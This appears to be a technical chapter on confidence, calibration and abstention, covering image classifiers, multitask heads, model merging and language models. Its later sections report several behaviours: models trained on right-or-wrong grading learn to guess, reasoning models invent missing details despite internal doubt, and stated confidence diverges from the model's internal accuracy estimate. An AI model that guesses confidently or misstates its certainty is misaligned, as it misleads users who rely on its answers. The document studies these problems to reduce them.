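The table shows average AUROC on CIFAR-10 over all tasks and steps. DER is a replay method that also stores the network's earlier logits, and WA rescales the weights of the newest classes. The TOOD scores include a bonus of half the gap between the two highest task energies.

| Method | Confidence | Energy | TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
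| iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| DER | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| WA | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

TOOD recovered most of iCaRL's 35-point fall on the first task, but iCaRL's average gain was only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. DER gained 8.1 points, but plain confidence was already about as good. So the correction helps mainly when a developer uses energy and the levels have drifted far apart, and it can't undo the crowding of the feature space.

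ElAraby and colleagues also argue that OOD forgetting and ordinary forgetting have different causes. Across methods, changes in the network's features correlated at 0.88 with lost accuracy but only 0.37 with lost AUROC, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. Each method contributed only one data point, so a moderate link between feature changes and lost AUROC remains possible.

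Calibration on the learned classes also gets worse. *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues) divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and measured accuracy and calibration error (ECE) after the last one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 64.4% | 14.6% |
| One after another, with replay | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| One after another, new images only | 7.9% | 72.4% |

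The two columns add up to about 80% in every row. If confidence was above accuracy throughout, that sum is the average confidence, so the networks were almost equally confident whether they were right 64% of the time or 8%.

Temperature scaling after each task doesn't fully solve the problem, because the validation images come only from the latest task. Li, Piccoli and colleagues therefore keep some validation images from earlier tasks and calibrate on both. For the network with replay, this reduced calibration error to 14.6%, compared with 23.7% using only the latest task's images.

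However, temperature scaling lowered accuracy to 15.3%, from 40.4% without calibration. It can't change a finished model's answers, but here training continued on the next task with the new temperature in place. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, raised accuracy to 46.8% and reduced calibration error to 26.0% with the stored validation images. A developer who only needs reliable confidence from the current version could fit the correction on a copy and continue training the uncorrected network.

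## Handling several tasks in one model

In multitask learning, a developer trains one network on data for every task from the start, usually with shared layers and a separate head for each task. Whether the heads ever need to give near-random outputs depends on whether the tasks share inputs.

### Shared inputs and separate inputs

Suppose one head judges whether the main object in a street photograph is near or far, and another names the object. Both questions have an answer for every street photograph, so the image is familiar to both heads and neither head's output should be near-random. The system needs both answers, so comparing the heads' confidence would serve no purpose.

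The animal and vehicle heads from the last section have separate inputs, so each should be near-random on the other's images.

One system can contain both cases. *Towards an Efficient ML System* (Park, Chung and Kwon, 2022) describes a car-sharing company whose customers send in photographs of the cars. One task is to find dents and scratches, and another is to find dirt. The developer can decide what each head should do by asking whether its task has an answer for the image.

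| Photograph | Damage head | Dirt head |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, undamaged car | Confident "no" | Confident "no" |
| Dented, muddy car | Confident "yes" | Confident "yes" |
| Receipt | Near-random | Near-random |

A head with a single yes-or-no output is near-random at 0.5. An output near 0 is a confident "no".

A missing label doesn't mean that an image is unfamiliar. A street photograph with an object label but no distance label still has a correct distance. A developer who used such photographs as outliers for the distance head would teach it to be unsure about distances on ordinary streets.

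### Training each head on the other tasks' images

When tasks have separate inputs, each task's images can serve as outliers for the other heads. Let D_t be the labelled images for task *t*, and O_t the images from other tasks that fit none of its K_t classes. The confidence loss from earlier, summed over the heads, is

$$L=\sum_t\left(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\bigl[-\ln p_t(y\mid x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O_t}\left[-\frac{1}{K_t}\sum_{k=1}^{K_t}\ln p_t(k\mid x)\right]\right)$$

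The procedure is:

1. Compare the label sets of every pair of tasks, including broader and narrower names for the same thing.
2. Where they overlap, give the image its proper label in both heads. A poodle from a dog-breed dataset is a "dog" for the animal head. If nobody knows whether an image fits a head's classes, leave it out of that head's loss.
3. Train each head on its own images as usual, and toward uniform output on the remaining images from other tasks.
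4. Check each head's calibration on its own held-out images, and its confidence on the other tasks' images.
5. In use, answer with the head that has the highest rescaled confidence, and abstain if every head's is low.
6. Test how often the system picks the right head, and add images that belong to no task.

Skipping the second step makes the losses conflict. If both losses apply equally to a photograph of a dog in a two-class animal head, the head's optimal confidence on it falls from 1 to 0.75.

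The weight λ affects how readily a head treats an image as familiar. With ten equally common tasks, nine in ten images are unfamiliar to each head, so matching the real proportions requires λ = 9. With λ = 1, each head behaves as if half of the images came from its own task.

Rescaling matters because a two-class head's confidence never falls below 0.5. Suppose a truck gets 0.55 from a two-class animal head and 0.50 from a ten-class vehicle head. The animal head has the higher raw confidence, although 0.55 is barely above chance for two classes. After rescaling, the confidences are 0.10 for the animal head and 0.44 for the vehicle head, so the model selects the vehicle head.

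Rescaling can't help with a blurred animal image that gets 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The animal head's rescaled confidence is 0, so the system would choose the vehicle head's answer even if its confidence were only 0.12. The system should abstain, but the rescaled confidences don't show that the image contains an animal. An extra "none of these" output in each head would preserve that information, and images from the other tasks can train this output from the start.

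### Choosing which head should answer

*Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a system picks the right head on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks. Its method, like MORE, trains an extra "unknown" output in each head on stored images from other tasks. At test time, it answers with the head that gives "unknown" the lowest probability, whereas MORE doesn't use that output at test time.

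The tasks arrived one at a time, so the first head initially had no outliers. A final alignment step therefore retrained all the heads on 2,000 stored images from all the tasks.

| Method | Right head chosen | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heads, highest probability | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary heads, largest logit | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| "Unknown" output, no alignment | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| "Unknown" output, with alignment | 72.8% | 69.6% |

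The third row shows the damage one overconfident head can do. The first head, trained without outliers, gave "unknown" a probability of almost zero for every image, so the model assigned the images of all ten tasks to that head. In joint training, every head has outliers from the beginning, which should prevent this failure.

After alignment, the average "unknown" probability was between 0.31 and 0.46 on a head's own images and at least 0.95 on images from other tasks. When the system picked the correct head, its answer was right 95.6% of the time, so most of the remaining errors came from picking the wrong head. These results support using other tasks' images as outliers, but they don't show that a uniform target would work as well as an "unknown" output.

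Another option is to let a general model choose which specialist models to use. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) started with a general network trained on 100 million images with 15,000 labels. They added 61 specialist networks, each covering 300 classes that the general network often confused. Each specialist also had a "dustbin" class for everything else, and half of its training images came from outside its specialty.

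That half-and-half mixture makes a specialist overestimate the probability that an image belongs to one of its classes, so Hinton and colleagues raised the dustbin logit after training by the logarithm of the oversampling factor. If a specialist's classes make up 2% of all images but half of its training set, the factor is 25 and the increase is 3.2. For an image with a logit of 2 for its best specialist class and 0 for the dustbin, this would lower the probability of that class from 0.88 to 0.23, ignoring the other classes.

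For each test image, the system chose which specialists to consult based on the general network's top class. It then looked for one distribution over all the classes that was close to the outputs of the general network and the chosen specialists. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.1%. The relative gain was 3.4% when one specialist covered the right class and 14.1% when ten or more did. Hinton and colleagues didn't test specialists without a dustbin class, so how much that class contributed to the gain is unknown.

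A developer who has all the data can also train a single head on all the classes, which avoids having to choose between heads. Park, Chung and Kwon compared this with a four-head network on their car photographs, using about 100 receipts and documents as unfamiliar images. They scored the single head by its largest logit and the four heads by their combined distance from uniform output.

| Model | AUROC, receipts | AUROC, documents |
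|---|---|---|
| One head for all classes | 0.958 | 0.971 |
| Four heads | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Separate dirt classifier | 0.884 | 0.853 |
| Separate damage classifier | 0.841 | 0.817 |

The four-head network did worse than even the separate classifiers, but its heads weren't trained to be near-random on each other's images. The scores also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several heads. On the original test photographs, the single head was slightly more accurate than the four-head network at finding damage (93.0% against 91.8%) and less accurate at finding dirt (93.7% against 95.7%).

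When an image has two right answers, such as "dent" and "dirt", a single softmax head has to split its probability between them. In a test with 100 such photographs, the head's top two answers were usually the two right ones, but a system that acts only on the top answer would still miss one.

None of these three experiments trained heads toward uniform output on other tasks' images with all the data available. The case for that procedure rests on reasoning and on the earlier outlier-exposure results for single-task models.

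### Filling in missing labels

Developers who combine datasets often find that each has labels for only one task. The simplest solution is to skip the loss for any missing label. Another is to use a model trained on one task to label the other tasks' images.

Filling in missing labels with a model's predictions can work well when the question has an answer for every image. In *Multi-Task Self-Training for Learning General Representations*, Ghiasi, Zoph and colleagues (2021) used separate teacher models for image classification, object detection, segmentation (naming the object at each pixel) and depth to fill in the missing labels. They then trained a single student network on both the original and predicted labels.

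They compared this student with a network trained only on the original labels of three combined datasets. After further training on six new datasets, the student scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on each one. The two networks' training images also came from the datasets in different proportions, so the added labels may not explain the whole gain.

The predicted labels were less useful for reproducing a teacher's own performance. A detection teacher scored 26.1 on its original task, while students trained from scratch on its labels for other image collections scored 20.6 and 20.7. The change of images and wrong labels may each explain part of the drop.

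Wrong labels are a larger danger when none of a task's classes fits the image. Suppose an animal classifier labels a collection of vehicles and predicts "cat" for a truck with 0.97 confidence. If the threshold for keeping labels is 0.95, the student's animal head is trained to label the truck "cat". The student then learns to be confident on images where it should be near-random, and further rounds of labelling can strengthen the mistake.

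A near-random teacher would give the truck about 0.5 for each animal, and the threshold would reject it. If the student trains on the full probabilities instead, the truck gets a nearly uniform target, the same one outlier exposure would give it. The student can then learn near-random output from its teacher without a separate penalty.

The threshold also has to suit the number of classes. Ghiasi and colleagues used 0.5 for detection and segmentation, where a low score can mean that no listed object is present. The same threshold would reject nothing from a two-class softmax head, because the higher of the two probabilities is always at least 0.5. If confidence is rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a raw confidence of 0.75 with two classes and 0.55 with ten. Ghiasi and colleagues didn't test whether teachers that are less confident on unfamiliar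 inputs produce better students, so this benefit is an inference.

### Merging models trained separately

Developers sometimes have several fine-tuned models but not the data to train them together. If all the models started from the same pretrained network, they can combine the weights directly. The change that fine-tuning made to the weights for task *t* is its task vector, τ_t. The merged weights are

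$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sum_t\lambda_t\tau_t$$

where θ_pre is the pretrained network's weights and λ_t sets how much of each task's change to include.

*AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) chooses the merging coefficients by minimising the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test images. On eight image tasks, average accuracy was 69.1% with one fixed coefficient, 80.1% with a coefficient chosen this way for each task and layer, and 88.9% with joint training on the original data.

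Entropy was a reasonable guide to prediction loss in these tests, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two. But the method is given the task each image belongs to. If images of trucks were sent to the head that classifies animals, minimising entropy would favour confident answers on them.

Suppose one choice of coefficients gives an average entropy of 0.10 on animals and 0.69 on trucks, both measured at the animal head, and another gives 0.20 on each. If half the images are animals and half are trucks, the overall averages are 0.40 and 0.20, so the method selects the second choice because its average is lower. That choice makes the head less certain about animals and more certain about trucks, the opposite of what the developer wants. These numbers are invented, and Yang, Wang and colleagues didn't test images sent to the wrong head.

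Tests with corrupted images show that lower entropy can accompany worse answers. When impulse noise was added, a model merged from four tasks with fixed coefficients was 49.1% accurate on satellite photographs, while the entropy-based version was only 30.8% accurate. The average over the four tasks doesn't show this drop, because it rose from 56.1% to 62.8%.

Later work raises similar doubts. *SyMerge* (2024) reports that entropy minimisation greatly reduced performance when it adjusted the classifier as well as the coefficients, and that entropy afterwards tracked the true loss less closely. *CALM* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes labels from each original model's most confident predictions, using the same number for each class. *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains the merged model to match the original models' probabilities and proves that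 this tightens an upper bound on the merged model's error. Both methods still depend on sending each image to the right original model.

Low confidence can also make merging worse. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, fine-tuned models with label smoothing, which moves each training label slightly toward a uniform distribution. The models' average accuracy on their own tasks fell only from 89.9% to 89.8%, but the merged models became much less accurate. The table shows average accuracy for three merging methods.

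| Merging method | Ordinary models | Low-confidence models | Low-confidence models after DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| TIES | 74.0% | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| Consensus | 74.8% | 54.6% | 67.7% |

DisTaC raises a model's confidence before the merge by training a copy, run at a higher temperature, to match the original's probabilities. If the original uses a temperature of 1 and the copy uses 2, the copy must double the differences between its logits. In the earlier ten-class example, logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes would become 8, 6 and 0. When the copy's temperature is set back to 1, its confidence in dog is 0.88, compared with the original's 0.66. Yoshida and colleagues recommend merging overconfident models and calibrating the result afterwards.

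This doesn't contradict the near-random target, because label smoothing lowers confidence on a model's own images. Yoshida and colleagues didn't test models that were confident on their own images and near-random on the others. Such models could still merge badly, because training the animal model to treat all vehicles alike may change the shared layers in ways that interfere with the vehicle model. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) attributes severe merging failures to incompatible tasks more than to the merging method, so adjusting confidence may not prevent every failure.

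A cautious developer merges the models first, then keeps the shared layers fixed and trains only the heads on a small set of images from every task. Each head learns to predict its own labels on images from its task, and a uniform distribution or "none of these" on the rest. Zhou and colleagues trained heads this way in their alignment step, but those heads had never gone through a merge. The developer then calibrates the heads and checks how often the system picks the right one, using images that were not used in either step.

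## Applying the standard to language models

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of answers, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax turns the model's logits into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Choosing every token near-randomly would produce a string of unrelated tokens, so the near-random target has to apply to whole answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that claims to be "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. That number is right if the model has no information about the date, but it can sound odd, and "I don't know" is more useful. A language model can write "I don't know" without any change to its design, which gives it the "none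 of these" answer that most classifiers lack.

The link between confidence and accuracy and the abstention thresholds derived earlier also apply to language models. However, it is harder to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, and its confidence can be measured in several ways.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The developer of an image classifier can check whether the training set contained apples. A large language model's training text is too large to check this way, and companies mostly don't publish it. Researchers therefore use substitutes for unfamiliar inputs, such as facts newer than the training data, invented people and places, and questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats some questions as unanswerable because the correct answer changed after the models' training data ended.

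A question about a familiar subject can still be unanswerable. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model may have read a great deal about prednisone and still need to ask for the weight. The question is more like a blurred photograph of a familiar object than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

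In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead measure unfamiliarity by how badly the model did before fine-tuning. For short factual questions, they sample 12 answers and count the wrong ones. Under this definition, a hard algebra problem is unfamiliar even if the model trained on thousands like it. The definition also guarantees that the original model does badly on unfamiliar questions, so the interesting result is what kind of wrong answer the fine-tuned model gives.

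A model can also answer some unusual questions correctly, as the Multi-NLI classifier did with image-caption sentences. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training data and mislead some models. A model's confidence on unusual questions should fall only if its accuracy does.

For plain facts, familiarity is a matter of degree. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. If 20% of the birthday facts in its training data appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of the total probability of unseen facts.

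The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which concerns the probabilities of whole texts. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated in this sense because it doesn't reproduce the training text. So the theorem doesn't rule out a model that makes few errors and whose stated confidence matches its accuracy.

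### Probabilities over answer options

A multiple-choice question turns a language model back into a classifier with a fixed list. The developer reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the list leaves out Canberra:

| Output | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Brisbane | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
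| Overconfident | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not offered |
| Near-random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Not offered |
| With a fifth option | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

With four options, the near-random output is a probability of 0.25 for each. As with the apple, every answer on the list is wrong, so a "none of these" option is better where the format allows it. That option also distinguishes a model that has ruled out all four cities from one that has never encountered Australia, since both would otherwise give each city 0.25.

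Ordinary pretraining can produce good probabilities when the right answer is among the options. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on four-option questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. As with image classifiers, these results don't show what the model will do when the right answer is missing.

Fine-tuning can change what a model falls back on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose that it learns a single "blind guess" for the fine-tuning questions it can't answer:

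$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}L(P,s_i)$$

where s_i is the training target for question *i* and L is the loss. This resembles the drift toward a constant prediction described earlier, except that the constant comes from the unfamiliar examples alone.

Researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on two sets of four-option questions. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 0.25 for each letter, and the second's approached 0.5 each for B and C. Training on the second set favoured the B and C split because it has an average loss of 0.69 on that set's unfamiliar examples, compared with 1.39 for uniform probabilities.

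In a similar experiment with open questions, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on how familiar the question was. These results come from one small model, with test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions.

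### Agreement among sampled answers

When a question has no list of options, next-token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. Suppose a model's answer to the question about Australia begins with "Canberra" or "The" with probability 0.3 each, and with "It" or "Australia" with probability 0.2 each. The entropy is 1.37, almost the same as for a random guess among four options. But if all four versions name Canberra, the model puts all its probability on one answer, and only the phrasing varies.

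The first token can also look certain when the answer isn't. A model may begin every answer about an obscure person with "She was born on" and then give a different date each time.

Measuring agreement in meaning avoids both problems. The developer samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. This is often called semantic entropy. Ten differently worded answers that all name Canberra have an entropy of 0. If ten answers about a birthday split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four dates, the entropy is 1.28.

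*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. In all ten trials, the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, so at least five answers agreed on a wrong number. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce common human misconceptions, so a wrong answer need not be a random guess.

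*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work, tests an agreement check. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The test used 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The table gives the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones. The share of wrong answers was calculated from the published scores and is accurate to within about a percentage point.

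| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it always removed some right ones. It also made each model generate two answers and a judgement instead of one answer.

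### Confidence stated in words

A developer can also ask a model for its confidence as a percentage. This takes only one answer and works when the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 unpublished four-option questions. They scored the stated probability *p* with a simplified Brier score, (p − y)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores

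$$0.25\times(0.25-1)^2+0.75\times(0.25-0)^2=0.1875$$

Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with calibrated confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models tended to give 25% confidence on these but were right far more often than that, so some of the questions were evidently guessable and the models were underconfident. The answer scale labelled 25 as random guessing, which may have encouraged models to choose it. Refusals also counted as random guesses at 25%, even though most refusals on questions about the wording of books were for copyright reasons.

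Small models can be much worse at stating their confidence accurately. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

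A model's internal values may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence lacks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' internal values that gives a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy. This direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Adjusting stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error.

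Newer models can predict somewhat better than chance which research problems they will solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts separated the conjectures it settled from the others with an AUROC of 0.714, but AUROC measures only ranking, so the forecasts could still all have been too high. The test also left out every problem on which the model expected to fail, so it can't show whether confidence is low where it should be.

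### Why grading can reward guessing

Suppose a model is 25% confident in its best answer. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or missing one, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. A guess pays under this scheme whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess earns

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times(-1)=-0.5$$

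and abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score admitting uncertainty lower than a fair answer with factual errors. They argue that developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess.

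The choice of score can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with −1 for wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Accuracy is also misleading for the agreement check in the previous table. The check lowered every model's accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 it raised every model's score. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question.

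Kang, Wallace and colleagues show that rewards can have this effect in training. They gave a small model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when doing so scored 0. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

This supports the mechanism, but doesn't show how much of the guessing by commercial models comes from benchmarks. Changing the instructions isn't enough to eliminate the guessing. In the 2026 paper, models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering.

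### Testing whether models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion, were out of date or left out necessary information. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything except the final question from ordinary problems. They used another language model to classify each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

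The main measure was recall, the share of questions a model should abstain on where it did abstain. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference to recall among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to have lower recall.

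Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Two such models had abstention recall 24% lower on average than the models they came from. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models did not abstain on unsolvable problems despite internal signs that they had detected them. The models in the AbstentionBench comparison, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the figures may not apply to current models.

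AA-Omniscience is a knowledge benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models. Its main index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest index, at 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 with an accuracy of 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrongly (67 minus 43) and abstained on about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time.

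The company calls this last figure the hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that never answers would get 0%, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

### How much abstention is worth it

Low confidence on unfamiliar questions prevents false claims, but a model that abstains too readily withholds correct answers. The 2026 paper measured both effects by running GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, the second time with instructions to always guess.

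| Instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about guessing | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Per 100 questions, abstaining withheld about 6 right answers and prevented about 56 wrong ones. Abstaining was worthwhile unless a wrong answer did less than about a tenth as much harm as a right one did good. That might be true for someone looking for leads to check, but not for someone relying on the answer for a drug dose.

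A model can also lose points by being underconfident. Suppose it states 25% confidence on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, which is more extreme underconfidence than in ConfidenceBench. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns −1, answering would earn an average of 0.2 points per question, but a model that followed its stated confidence would abstain and earn nothing.

Developers can train a model to abstain more or less often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. To check whether a model abstains too often, a developer can make it answer a random sample of the questions it declined and grade the answers. In the GPT-5-mini test, only about 9% of the additional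 answers were right, so abstaining on those questions was justified.
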